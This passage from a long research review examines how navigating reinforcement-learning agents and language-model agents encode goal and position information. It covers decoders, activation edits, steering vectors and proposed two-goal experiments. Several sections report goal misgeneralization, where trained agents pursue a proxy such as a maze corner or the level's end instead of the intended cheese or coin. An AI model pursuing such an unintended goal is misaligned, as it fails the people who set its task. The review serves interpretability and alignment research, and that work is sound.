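Fang and Rajan also blocked the query's attention to selected tokens. Blocking made little difference in the first and third layers. In the second layer, performance fell when the query couldn't attend to tokens near the agent or near the goal, but not when it couldn't attend to those in between, which a network planning a route square by square would need. Fang and Rajan conclude that the second layer compares the two positions, finds the angle and passes it on for the choice of action. The experiment shows that the network needs information from around the goal at that stage, but not that the action depends on the angle in particular, because blocking those tokens also removes the goal's position and anything else they contain.

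Unlike Banino and colleagues' agent, the network did not need its heading to choose a move. It moved up, down, left or right on a fixed grid, so an angle in the grid's frame was enough.

Fang and Rajan trained the same kind of network on branching mazes, where the straight-line direction to the goal is of little use. The network seems to have marked the tokens that lay on the path between the entrance and the goal. If the agent's current square was on that path, the network took the action from the marked tokens. Otherwise, the agent headed back toward the entrance. A search for a goal angle could easily miss this marked path, even though the network could find the goal.

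## What happens when a position or goal code is changed

Editing an agent's goal code can send it to a place with no goal. It is harder to tell whether the edit changed the agent's information about its environment or the goal it is pursuing.

### The code of another place

In 2018, Banino and colleagues let their agent navigate to the goal and then replaced its saved goal code with the code for a randomly chosen location in the arena. The agent went straight to that location and circled it. Rats behave similarly in a Morris water maze when an experimenter removes the platform.

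The policy acts on the goal code, because a change in the critic's reward prediction alone would not turn the agent toward an empty patch of floor. The agent had also already visited the real goal, so any memory of it that the LSTM had formed on its own was too weak to outweigh the substituted code.

Suppose the real goal is at (5,5) and the researchers insert the code for (1,4). The agent may then falsely believe that the reward is at (1,4) and go there to get it. Or the code may work as a destination, so that the agent goes to (1,4) without any expectation of what it will find. The path is the same in both cases. The agent has a single slot for a goal, and throughout training that slot held the place where the agent had last earned 10 points, which was also the best place to go next. Nothing in training required the network to represent the reward's location and the agent's destination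 separately. Banino and colleagues present the test as evidence that the goal code contains enough information to reach an arbitrary location, which is true whether the insertion changed the agent's belief or its destination.

The circling could be a search by an agent that expects a reward, but an agent that merely steers toward a point would also overshoot, turn round and overshoot again. In training, the simulator moved the agent away as soon as it reached the goal, so the agent had no chance to learn what to do at a goal that gives no reward.

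Researchers can also leave the goal alone and change the code for a place. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) describes an agent that learns a representation of each state and heads for states whose representation resembles the goal's. When the researchers made the representation of one patch of the environment match the goal's, the agent often detoured into the patch, even on runs where it later reached the real goal. The agent may have mistaken the patch for the goal, but this is hard to tell because it again uses similarity to the goal both to recognise the goal and to choose where to go. These two roles would be easier to separate in a network that handles them in different parts. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes such edits for language models, in which one transplant changes what an attention head looks for and another changes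 what it finds.

### Cheese in the corner

It is easier to see an agent choose when it has two possible targets. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained several such agents in environments where the intended goal always coincided with something else. Their maze agents were feedforward networks that took an image of the maze as input and learned by PPO to reach a piece of cheese. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents ignored it and went to the corner.

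They separate this from simple incompetence with a formal test. If τ is the agent's path, goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward and

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

where p_agt is the probability of the path averaged over policies that pursue some reward, and p_dev is its probability averaged over arbitrary policies. In a small grid world, an agent that walked to where the goal had been in training had a negative log probability of 14.1 as a goal-seeker and 30 as an arbitrary policy. Lower numbers mean a more probable path, so the test classed it as goal-directed. An agent that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere scored 72 and 69, and the test classed it as not goal-directed. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so for the maze agent the researchers relied on a plausible description of where it went.

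More varied training reduces the problem. As Langosco and colleagues enlarged the region where the cheese could appear, their agents found cheese elsewhere more often, although they kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large. In CoinRun, a video game where the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level, placing it at random in 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could collect coins anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls a level "distinguishing" if the intended goal and its substitute lead to different behaviour. With the cheese fixed in the corner, no training maze was distinguishing, so agents earned the same reward whether they sought the cheese or the corner.

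The CoinRun agent also shows why predicted reward is a poor guide to an agent's destination. Its critic gave high values to the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just in front of the wall, but the agent went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. A trained policy doesn't use the critic to choose actions, so the critic's estimate can't be taken as the belief that guides the agent.

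More recent work suggests that such unintended preferences are orderly and can outlast later training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular shape and colour in 8 × 8 mazes, most of them on one object and then another. They then gave each agent mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They assigned each object a score and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

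1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

so a difference of 1 gives A a 73 percent chance. The scores correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7 percent of pairs left out of the fitting. Features of the first training object continued to attract agents after they had trained on the second, even if the second didn't share them.

Shape generally mattered more than colour. But colour mattered more in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time. Neither result shows what happened inside the network.

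### Which target the maze network takes

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the internals of one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which had been trained with the cheese anywhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went toward the top right corner.

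The agent starts at the bottom left, and in many mazes there is a junction where the route to the cheese and the route to the corner part. Mini and colleagues call it the decision square. In 5,239 mazes with such a junction, the agent reached the cheese 71.4 percent of the time, so someone who always predicted "cheese" would be right that often. A logistic regression using three distances was right 82.4 percent of the time, which removes a little over a third of the errors. The agent was less likely to reach the cheese if the cheese lay

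- farther from the top right corner in a straight line,
- more steps from the decision square, or
- farther from the decision square in a straight line.

Leaving out the distance between the cheese and the corner lowered the accuracy to 75.9 percent, while leaving out either of the other two variables lowered it by less than one percentage point. Much of the regression's predictive power therefore comes from how close the cheese is to its location in training.

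The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese shouldn't matter to an efficient agent, because the mazes have no loops and the number of steps determines how long the trip takes. Mini and colleagues found that it did have an effect, and they conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it. The direction of the effect was stable when they repeated the regression on different subsets of the data, but the effect is small, since removing this distance reduced the regression's performance by only 0.7 points.

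The regression describes when the agent ignores the cheese. It can't show whether the network fails to register distant cheese or registers it but the agent goes to the corner anyway.

### Eleven channels and one edited activation

Each layer of the convolutional network applies the same small pattern detectors at every position in the image, and each detector's output is a channel, a grid of activity laid out like the image. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels of 16 × 16 units, or 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues inspected images of these channels for mazes with the cheese in different places and found 11 in which the activity moved with the cheese. In channel 55, for example, a patch of positive activity marks the cheese's location.

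To test whether the 11 channels carry only the location of the cheese, the researchers ran the network on one maze, copied the channels' activity, and inserted it while the network processed another maze. If the channels carry only that location, activity from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing. Over 200 mazes, such activity changed the most likely action at the decision square in 11 percent of cases, compared with 40 percent for activity from mazes with the cheese elsewhere.

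The 29-point difference is good evidence that the network uses the cheese location in these channels. The 11 percent suggests that the channels also carry something else, perhaps about the walls. In the remaining 60 percent of cases with the cheese elsewhere, the network may still have used the new location, since the old and new locations may have been down the same branch, or the network may have been heading for the corner both times.

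A second measurement gave weaker results. Mini and colleagues averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes and compared the 11 channels with 11 others picked at random.

| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 that track the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 others | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Small averages are expected because most squares in a maze offer only one sensible move. But swapping the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect than swapping the others even when the cheese was in the same place. Mini and colleagues accept that the figures are weaker than they would be if the channels depended only on the cheese's location. They suggest that their selection may have favoured channels that strongly influence the network's actions in general.

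Mini and colleagues also edited the code by hand. When they set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, the agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. An agent can also change its path without changing its target. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* edited the plan of an agent that plays Sokoban, marking squares on the short route as ones the agent would never step onto and marking a direction of movement on a longer route. The edit counted as successful if the agent still solved the puzzle but took the longer route. Mini and colleagues' mazes have only one direct route between any two squares, so an agent that heads down a different branch is probably heading for a different target.

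To measure how well an edit redirects the agent, they took the probabilities of the actions on the direct path to the target, multiplied them and took the root for the number of steps t:

P = (π₁ × π₂ × … × πₜ)^(1/t)

For three steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6, P is 0.27^(1/3), or about 0.65. With no cheese in the maze, editing channel 55 gave an average P of 0.647 over all target squares in 13 × 13 mazes, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. These are per-step averages, not success rates. An agent with a 0.695 chance of the right move at each of ten steps would follow the path without a mistake less than 3 percent of the time, although it might still arrive after a detour.

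Putting real cheese at the target redirected the agent more effectively than either edit, even though the researchers had chosen the edit strengths that redirected it most. The network must therefore have ways of locating cheese that the 11 channels don't cover.

### A location the network doesn't always follow

The edited network sometimes ignored the target location, just as the original network sometimes ignored real cheese. The edits worked less well when the target was farther from the route to the top right corner. When Mini and colleagues inserted activity from mazes with cheese in the bottom right, the agent usually still went to the top right.

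One explanation is that the channels carry the cheese's location to later layers, which weigh it against the attraction of the corner. The agent could then go elsewhere even when the location code is accurate. This would fit the regression, in which greater distance makes the agent less likely to reach the cheese. But the experiments don't rule out a failure of perception. The signal could fade before it reaches the layers that choose the action, or the channels that the researchers didn't edit could carry conflicting information.

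Mini and colleagues also computed a "cheese vector", the network's activity with the cheese in the maze minus its activity without it, and subtracted this vector from the network's activity as the agent moved around. Across 100 mazes, the agent became much less likely to head for the cheese at the decision square. The subtraction seems to hide cheese at a particular location rather than weaken the goal of reaching it. The agent often behaved exactly as it did when the researchers removed the cheese, although in a few mazes the effects differed, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze. Adding the vector made the agent no more likely to seek cheese, perhaps because cheese that is already visible can't be made much more visible.

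Mini and colleagues made a similar vector for the corner. They altered a maze so that the agent could reach a point higher up in the top right, then subtracted the network's activity in the original maze from its activity in the altered one. Adding this vector made the agent more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it didn't make the agent less likely to go there. They suggest that the network tracks the priority of going to the corner. If so, adding the vector changes the agent's preference. It could equally change the agent's knowledge, because the vector comes from a maze with a new path and may simply represent that path.

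These results may not carry over to agents that remember their goals. The maze network receives an image of the entire maze at every step and has no memory, so its cheese code only has to reflect the current image. The code's map-like form comes largely from the architecture, since any convolutional detector that responds to cheese will be most active at the cheese's position in the image. In a recurrent agent, a goal code has to last for many steps and may be spread over units with no spatial arrangement. Visual inspection, which found the 11 channels here, could easily miss such a code.

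### Edits that have no effect

Editing a code can also have no effect, even when the code can be decoded. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a grid written as text and had it choose one move at a time. A decoder with one hidden layer could locate the agent and the goal from the model's activations, with an average error of less than two squares even on a 15 × 15 grid.

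The researchers then made pairs of 7 × 7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and required different moves. They copied activity from the model's run on one grid into its run on the other. Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers at once did change it, but only at the tokens for the grid or at the token just before the answer.

The single-layer edits left the original version in the other layers, so their failure doesn't show that the model ignores the goal's location. The full edit succeeded, but it doesn't isolate a goal code. Replacing every layer at the grid's tokens is almost the same as giving the model the other grid as input, and replacing every layer just before the answer may copy a decision the model has already made.

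Arghal and colleagues also used decoding to study why the model makes mistakes. For each step, they reconstructed the grid from the decoder's output and worked out the best moves on it. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. They conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than from a lack of goal-directedness. But the decoder also makes mistakes. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded grid, between 61 and 87 percent, depending on the grid's size, were right on the real one. In those cases the model apparently had better information than the decoder could extract.

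### Better goal codes and better position codes

An agent may also miss a goal because it makes poor use of its own position. In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) directly compared how agents use position and goal information. Their agents controlled simulated bodies in mazes and received the goal as an input. The agents learned offline, from recorded journeys rather than by trying actions themselves.

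Researchers often describe a goal to such an agent by listing its distances from a set of landmarks, measured along the corridors. Agents normally learn these distances from the recordings. Sakib and colleagues calculated them exactly, then corrupted them or replaced them with random numbers. They also gave some agents an additional code for the agent's own position. The table shows success rates for a learning method called GCIVL in antmaze-large, where the agent steers a four-legged body through a large maze.

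| Goal input | Additional position input | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Learned distances | None | 32.2% |
| Exact distances | None | 30.0% |
| Random numbers for each goal square | None | 31.9% |
| Learned distances | Position features | 83.9% |
| Plain goal, no distances | None | 15.7% |
| Plain goal, no distances | Position features | 71.0% |

Exact distances were no better than random numbers. Even noise that put distant goals in roughly reverse order lowered success by only 6.4 points, which could be chance. But the agents still used the goal. Each goal square had its own fixed list of random numbers, which identified the square the agent was supposed to reach. Sakib and colleagues trained a new agent for each condition, whereas Banino and colleagues changed the goal code in an agent that had already learned to use it. If one of Sakib and colleagues' trained agents were given the random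 code of a different square, it would probably go to that square.

The position features are sines and cosines of the agent's coordinates:

sin(2πBp) and cos(2πBp)

where p is the position and B is a fixed table of random numbers that sets the direction and wavelength of each wave. For a wave that runs east and repeats every 8 squares, the sine and cosine are (0,1) at the start, (1,0) after 2 squares and (0,−1) after 4. Each feature varies in parallel bands across the floor, much like the band-like units in networks trained to path-integrate. There were 256 features in all.

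The agents' coordinates were already among the 29 numbers that described the body's state, so the features only presented the same information in a different form. Making the network wider had no effect, and rescaling the coordinates reduced success to 7.1 percent. The features didn't help in pointmaze, where the agent is a single point and its coordinates make up half of a four-number input.

It is not clear why the features help, and Sakib and colleagues leave the question open. The longest wavelength tested, about 8 squares, worked best, even though it separates neighbouring squares the least. This is surprising because two squares on opposite sides of a wall have almost the same coordinates but may require different moves, so features that separate them more might be expected to work better.

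The gain also depends on the learning method. CRL, which trains a critic to recognise goals that lie ahead on the same journey, already succeeded 80.8 percent of the time in this maze. Adding an exact position code raised that to 89.9 percent, but adding exact goal distances made no clear difference.

Goal codes can matter more if the network combines its inputs differently. In the experiments above, the network received the agent's state and the goal code as one list. Sakib and colleagues also tried attention, where the agent's state determined which landmark distances the policy and the value estimate used. Success rose to 63.2 percent with exact distances, but only to 36.1 percent with learned ones. The original agents with exact distances had therefore received useful information about the goal that they couldn't use. They failed to reach the goal about 70 percent of the time, and better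 position features or a different way of combining the inputs prevented many of those failures without changing the goal they were trained to reach.

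## Telling knowledge of a goal from the choice to pursue it

An agent can know where a goal is and still go somewhere else. To show this, researchers need to decode the goal's location from the agent's activity on a trip where the agent could reach the goal but heads for another target. The decoding is harder to interpret than the behavior, because a decoder can recover the direction to a goal even from a network that has no goal code.

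### A goal that never moves

Suppose the goal is at (9,9) in every episode. For an agent at (x,y), the displacement to the goal is (9 − x, 9 − y), so a linear decoder that can recover x and y can also recover the displacement by flipping their signs and adding 9.

| Agent's position | Displacement to the goal | Bearing |
|---|---|---|
| (5,6) | (4,3) | 37° |
| (6,5) | (3,4) | 53° |
| (9,4) | (0,5) | 90° |

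The network supplies the position, and the 9 is a constant in the decoder. Place-like units work as well as coordinates. The decoder can weight each unit by the cosine of the bearing from that unit's field to (9,9), and the weighted sum then approximates the cosine of the bearing from the agent to (9,9), wherever the agent is.

One check is to train a second decoder for the direction to a spot that has never held a goal, such as (2,7). If it does as well as the goal decoder, both probably rely on the position code. A better score for the goal is only weak evidence of a goal code, since place-like units clustered around the goal, as in Vijayabaskaran and Cheng's agents, would also improve that score.

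Moving the goal between episodes makes the constant useless, but the agent's position still helps predict the goal's direction. An agent beside the west wall will usually have the goal to its east. If agent and goal are equally likely to be anywhere in a square arena, a decoder that knows only the agent's position predicts the eastward displacement with a correlation of 0.71. A decoder's correlation must exceed 0.71 to be evidence that it has any information about the goal.

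### Walking straight to the goal

On open floor, a competent agent walks toward its goal. A decoder trained on such trips can therefore predict the goal's direction by reading the agent's chosen action.

In an environment other than Sokoban, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* reports decoders that could predict from a recurrent agent's memory which squares it would step off over the next 16 steps. The scores were fairly low, and the paper suggests that these squares only correlate with what the agent is actually planning. Even so, decoding part of the agent's upcoming path can reveal roughly where the goal is.

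Walls help to separate the direction of the goal from the direction of travel. If the agent is at (5,5), the goal is at (9,9) and a wall forces the agent to start by going west, the goal's bearing is 45 degrees and the direction of travel is 180. A decoder that still returns 45 isn't reading the next step. But the agent is still on its way to the goal, so the decoder could be reading either a memory of the goal's location or the agent's current destination. Separating these requires a task that gives the agent a second place to go.

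### Two remembered goals

A suitable task could run as follows:

1. Two unmarked spots, A and B, take new positions in every episode. The agent explores until it has entered both. Entering A turns the image blue for a moment, and entering B turns it red.
2. The simulator moves the agent to a new start and shows a blue or red signal. Blue means that A pays 10 points and B pays nothing, and red means the reverse.
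3. After each arrival the simulator moves the agent again and may change the signal, so it pays to remember both spots.

The agent receives only the image, the signal, its last action and its last reward, and it learns from reward alone. Giving it coordinates or a saved goal code would build in what the network is supposed to learn.

Jude and Hennig (2020), in *Hippocampal representations emerge when training recurrent neural networks*, trained a recurrent network to predict its sensory input, then added Q-learning on a related task, a maze where a delayed cue determined which actions were rewarded. Many units became selective for the cue or for the choice. A network trained on A and B would probably develop both kinds of unit too, and neither would encode a goal's location.

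If researchers place A and B at random, the eastward displacements to A and to B have a correlation of 0.5, because both depend on the agent's position. A decoder that read only B's direction would then predict A's direction better than chance. Placing A and B in independent random directions from the agent's starting point avoids this, provided the analysis uses only the first few steps of each trip, because A later tends to be behind an agent that is walking to B.

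Researchers can then train a decoder for A's direction on trips to A and test it on trips to B. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* describes this kind of test as cross-condition generalization, because the decoder has to work in conditions absent from its training data. Researchers can also train a second decoder for A's direction on both kinds of trip.

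The correlations below are invented, on the assumption that either code alone would allow a correlation of 0.90 and that the noise in the two codes is independent. All three result columns are for trips to B.

| What the network holds | Trained on trips to A, compared with A's direction | Same decoder, compared with B's direction | Trained on both, compared with A's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A location code for each goal | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
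| A code for the current destination | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Both | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary decoding test on new trips to A would give 0.90 or more in each of the top three rows, so it couldn't distinguish them. If the network holds both codes, they agree on every trip to A. A decoder trained only on those trips spreads its weights over both codes, so on trips to B it returns a mixture of the two directions. Training on trips to both A and B makes the decoder rely on the location code, because only that code always indicates A.

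Researchers have to score the two kinds of trip separately. If the agent had only a destination code, the decoder trained on both kinds would have a correlation of 0.45 across all trips, even though its output would contain no information about A on trips to B.

Real results would be less tidy. Any agent that walks purposefully encodes its next action somewhere in its activity, so an agent with only location codes would look a little like one with both kinds of code. An agent in the bottom row might still earn points by searching. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) measures success and knowledge separately for this reason. Its agents must steer a hidden machine whose state they could infer from the symbols they have seen, but the paper warns that an agent may earn its reward through a shortcut instead.

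### When the decoder fails on trips to B

An agent may still remember A even if a decoder for A's direction works on trips to A and fails on trips to B. The network might keep the current target in one set of units and the other goal in another. The decoder trained on trips to A would then read the current-target units and return B's direction on trips to B, so the network would appear to hold only a destination code. A third decoder, trained and tested only on trips to B, would find A's direction in the other units.

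The human hippocampus may do something similar. Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, recorded 726 neurons while 21 people used a joystick to chase fleeing squares, called prey, across a screen. When there were two prey, participants could choose which to pursue. The position of the prey they eventually caught affected 26.3 percent of the neurons, and the position of the other prey affected 19.0 percent, against 5 percent expected by chance. So some neurons tracked a target that the person was not chasing.

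They then trained a classifier to tell from the neurons' activity whether the chosen prey was on the left or the right, and applied it to the unchosen prey. It was right 26 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, so its answers were consistently related to the unchosen prey's side, but with left and right reversed. In the test with A and B, a code like this would produce a negative correlation, which a search for high scores alone would miss.

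Some of the reversal may come from how the prey moved. They fled from the participant's marker, which was following the chosen prey, so the unchosen prey probably tended to be on the opposite side of the screen. Neurons that tracked only the chosen prey would then seem to carry a reversed code for the other. This is less of a problem for the 19.0 percent figure, which comes from a model that fits all the positions together. Both prey were also visible, so the experiment shows divided attention and doesn't involve memory.

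An agent may also store a goal in its connection weights, where it can't be decoded from the agent's activity. The agent in *One-shot learning of paired association navigation with biologically plausible schemas* (2021) stores pairs of flavours and coordinates by changing its connection weights. When it receives a flavour, its output units produce the x and y coordinates of the matching goal. While the agent is acting on the flavour for one goal, another goal's coordinates need not appear in its activity.

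If A moves every episode, a recurrent agent with frozen weights can carry A's new location only in its hidden state. Suppose the agent travels to B, the signal then changes from red to blue, and the agent goes straight to A from a new start. Its hidden state must have kept A's location during the trip to B. If linear decoders failed to recover the location during that trip, the hidden state encoded it in a form they couldn't read.

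### Moving a goal the agent isn't pursuing

When Banino and colleagues substituted another place's goal code, they may have changed either the agent's belief about where the reward was or its choice of destination. In a task with two goals, A and B, researchers can separate these possibilities by editing the agent's code for A's location while it is heading to B, then observing where it goes when it later seeks A.

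If W is the matrix of decoder weights for A's coordinates, the smallest change in the hidden state that shifts the decoded location by δ is

Δh = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹δ

For a single coordinate and two units with weights 0.6 and 0.8, adding 3 to the first unit and 4 to the second shifts the decoded value by 5, since 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Adding B's decoder to W and requiring its output to stay the same keeps B's decoded location fixed.

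Suppose A is at (2,8) and the edit moves A's decoded location to (8,8) while the signal is red. If the code is a memory that doesn't affect the current trip, the agent should continue to B and go to (8,8) when the signal turns blue. An immediate turn toward (8,8) would mean the edit had changed the agent's destination. The delay matters because a destination code for B should not send the agent to A's false location later.

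If the agent gets lost, the edit may have damaged something else. Edits of the same size in random directions would show how much disruption to expect. Moving B's decoded location while B is rewarded would show whether this kind of edit can redirect the agent. Without that result, an undisturbed trip to B is weak evidence. The edit may also fail because the decoder's weights show where information can be read, but the policy may read it from elsewhere. An alternative is to copy activity from an episode in which A is somewhere else and everything relevant to B is the same.

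### Changing what a goal pays

A goal's location and value can change independently, so researchers can change one and test whether the code for the other changes. Suppose both goals now give points, and the signal shows how many. If the goals are equally far away and A drops from 10 points to 2 while B stays at 5, the agent should go to B. If the network has a location code for A, a decoder should locate A as accurately after the change as before.

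This works only if the agent was trained with varied rewards. If it had always received 10 points for A, it would not have learned what a different number on the signal meant. Changing the reward in the simulator would not affect a network with frozen weights until the agent reached A, and might not affect it even then.

The goals also need to be equally far away, because going to the one with the smaller reward can be the better choice. With a discount factor of 0.99, 10 points at A, 100 decisions away, are worth 3.7 now. Five points at B, 20 decisions away, are worth 4.1, so training rewards the agent for choosing B over A.

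If A becomes harder to decode when its value falls, the agent may have discarded a location it no longer needed, much as the blind agents seem to lose track of detours. Raising A's value again before the agent revisits it would test this. If the agent then goes straight back to A, it has kept the location.

These tests also require proof that the agent can reach A. Trips with a blue signal provide it if they use the same starts and open doors as trips with a red one. An agent that reaches A on 95 percent of blue trips and 3 percent of red ones is very likely choosing whether to go there. If it reached A on only 20 percent of blue trips, its absence on red ones would be weak evidence of a choice.

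Studies of goal misgeneralization use similar checks. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* scored its agents on both the intended goal and the substitute, to make sure that agents with poor scores on the intended goal were competently pursuing something else. In a game about collecting keys to open chests, the substitute was hard to define, so the researchers counted keys. Each of the relevant levels had at most three chests within reach, so an agent carrying more than three keys was probably collecting them for their own sake. An agent on its way to B can also cross A by accident. Langosco and colleagues dealt with this kind of accidental success by measuring how often an agent would run into an invisible coin.

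### One code for place and value

A sceptic could object that these tests look for a separation between knowing where a goal is and choosing to pursue it, which reward training does not require. The critic's estimate of future reward rises as the agent approaches a goal, so a map of those estimates peaks at the goal. The peak's position gives the goal's location, its height gives the goal's value, and the agent can reach the goal by moving toward higher estimates. In such a network, setting goal A's value to zero would remove the peak, and with it all the network's information about where A is.

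That is possible, but it needn't be all or nothing. If w₁ is the list of decoder weights for a goal's location along one axis and w₂ the list for its value, their overlap is

cos φ = (w₁ · w₂) ÷ (‖w₁‖ ‖w₂‖)

With two units and weights of (0.8, 0.6) for location and (0, 1) for value, the overlap is 0.6. Adding 1 to the second unit raises the decoded value by 1 but also shifts the decoded location by 0.6. Adding (−0.48, 0.64) instead raises the value by 0.64 without changing the decoded location. As the overlap approaches 1, changing the value by a given amount while keeping the location fixed requires larger edits, and at 1 no edit can change the value without moving the goal. To measure how far behaviour follows the same pattern, researchers can check whether an edit that makes the agent less likely to choose A also changes where it goes when it does choose A.

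Recordings from brains are consistent with a partial separation between knowing a goal and choosing to pursue it. *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization* (2023) suggests that a single population of neurons represents both abstract value and the value of whatever is at a particular position. In flies, separate cells carry the goal direction and the steering signal, so it is at least possible for a brain to separate the two.

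The training environment probably affects the amount of overlap. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) calculated the most efficient codes for position and reward in a set of rooms. If the reward was in one of two fixed places in every room, the same units responded to both position and reward. Separate units responded to each if some rooms had randomly scattered rewards, so that every combination of position and reward could occur. The paper uses this to explain why one experiment found that rats' grid patterns warped toward rewards, while another found that the patterns rotated but still coded only space.

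In the test with A and B, varying the locations and payments freely makes the results easier to interpret, but it may also cause the network to encode them separately. Finding separate codes in an agent trained this way would not show that an agent trained with one fixed goal also has them.

### A model with separate maps

Designers can also impose the separation. *A Reinforcement Learning-Based Model for Mapping and Goal-Directed Navigation* (Dukenbaev, Gerstenslager and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot with place cells of three sizes and one reward cell per goal at each size. In the first experiment, the reward weights stayed frozen while the robot explored and its place cells developed fields. The robot then found the goal, and the program replayed its recent place-cell activity in reverse order. This connected each replayed place cell to the reward cell, with weaker connections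 for cells active earlier in the journey.

If v lists the place cells' activity and w their connections to the reward cell, the reward cell's activity is

(w · v) ÷ Σv

Two active place cells with activities of 0.6 and 0.2 and weights of 1 and 0.2 give (0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.8. To choose a direction, the robot predicts the place-cell activity that a step in each of eight directions would produce and favours the directions with the highest predicted reward.

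The map of space can't depend on the goal in this experiment, because it was complete before the robot found the goal. In a second experiment, learning continued in all the connections as the robot travelled, so the goal could affect the place fields by changing the robot's routes.

But the model doesn't separate the goal's location from its value. Both are in w. A further learning rule adjusts these weights after each observed reward R:

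w ← w + η(R − w · v)v

If the goal stopped giving reward, R would be 0 there. With one active place cell at an activity of 1 and a learning rate η of 0.1, the weight would shrink by a tenth at each update and fall to 12 percent of its original value after 20 updates. The robot would lose the goal's location because the goal no longer gave reward, as the sceptic predicts. Dukenbaev and colleagues tested only a fixed goal that kept giving reward, and leave multiple goals to future work.

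A version with two goals, A and B, would still be useful for checking the decoders. *Rapid Learning of Spatial Representations for Goal-Directed Navigation* (2022) describes an earlier model in which each goal has its own reward cell. If only B's reward cell controls the agent's movement, A's cell still responds to how close the agent is to A. Researchers would know exactly what information about A the model contained, and could test whether their decoders could recover it.

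### A language model's map and its moves

Among trained agents, the closest match to these tests comes from language models in grid worlds. Arghal and colleagues (2026) varied the goal's position between grids, so their decoder couldn't succeed by always predicting the same location. However, the goal was in the prompt at every step, so the model didn't have to remember it.

On average, 82.5 percent of the model's moves were among the best ones on the decoded grid, compared with 86.9 percent on the real grid, so the real grid predicted the model's moves better. Arghal and colleagues point out that the decoder often marked several neighbouring squares as the goal, and that picking the most likely one hides this uncertainty. When they allowed several candidate squares, the decoded grids accounted for more of the moves than the real one did. But if a move counts as right whenever it suits any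 candidate, extra candidates can only raise the score.

They also decoded the model's future moves from its activity before and after it wrote out its reasoning. Accuracy for the next move rose from 41.5 to 66.5 percent after the reasoning, while accuracy for the squares of the grid fell from about 75 to 60 percent. A decoder for goal direction that used the later activity could therefore easily be detecting the chosen move instead of the direction of the goal.

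Some of the grids also contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. Without the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. When two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them, the model picked up the key 67.3 percent of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. They didn't report whether the goal was still decodable on the moves toward the key, which would be needed to connect this behaviour to knowledge of the goal.

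A follow-up study, *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), separates the information a model has from the goals it appears to pursue. The study decoded probabilities for the model's position and for whether it had the key and the door was open. It then estimated the value of each situation to the model by finding the values that best explained its moves. The belief-action gap is the expected value of the best move, given the decoded probabilities, minus that of the move the model made.

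Suppose the decoder gives an 80 percent chance of situation 1 and 20 percent of situation 2:

| Move | Value in situation 1 | Value in situation 2 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Right | 1 | 6 | 2 |

If the model goes right, the gap is 4 − 2 = 2. Its uncertainty about the situation doesn't justify the move, because left was better even after accounting for it.

Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, although the decoded position became less certain. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning brought the moves into line with the model's information without making that information more precise. However, a large gap may mean that the estimated values are wrong, since before reasoning they predicted only 29.2 percent of moves in situations left out of the fitting, compared with 25 percent for guessing among four moves.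 All the decisions also came from one fixed layout, so the experiment can't distinguish a code for the goal from a code for position.

Okcu and colleagues describe three more direct cases, in which the model walked into a wall although it correctly answered, when asked, that the way was blocked. They asked the question in a separate run, so the model may not have used the same information when it moved. When they inserted reasoning text from another decision, the model's move followed that text, but editing its internal activity during reasoning gave them only limited control over its choice.

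### Robots that go to the old target

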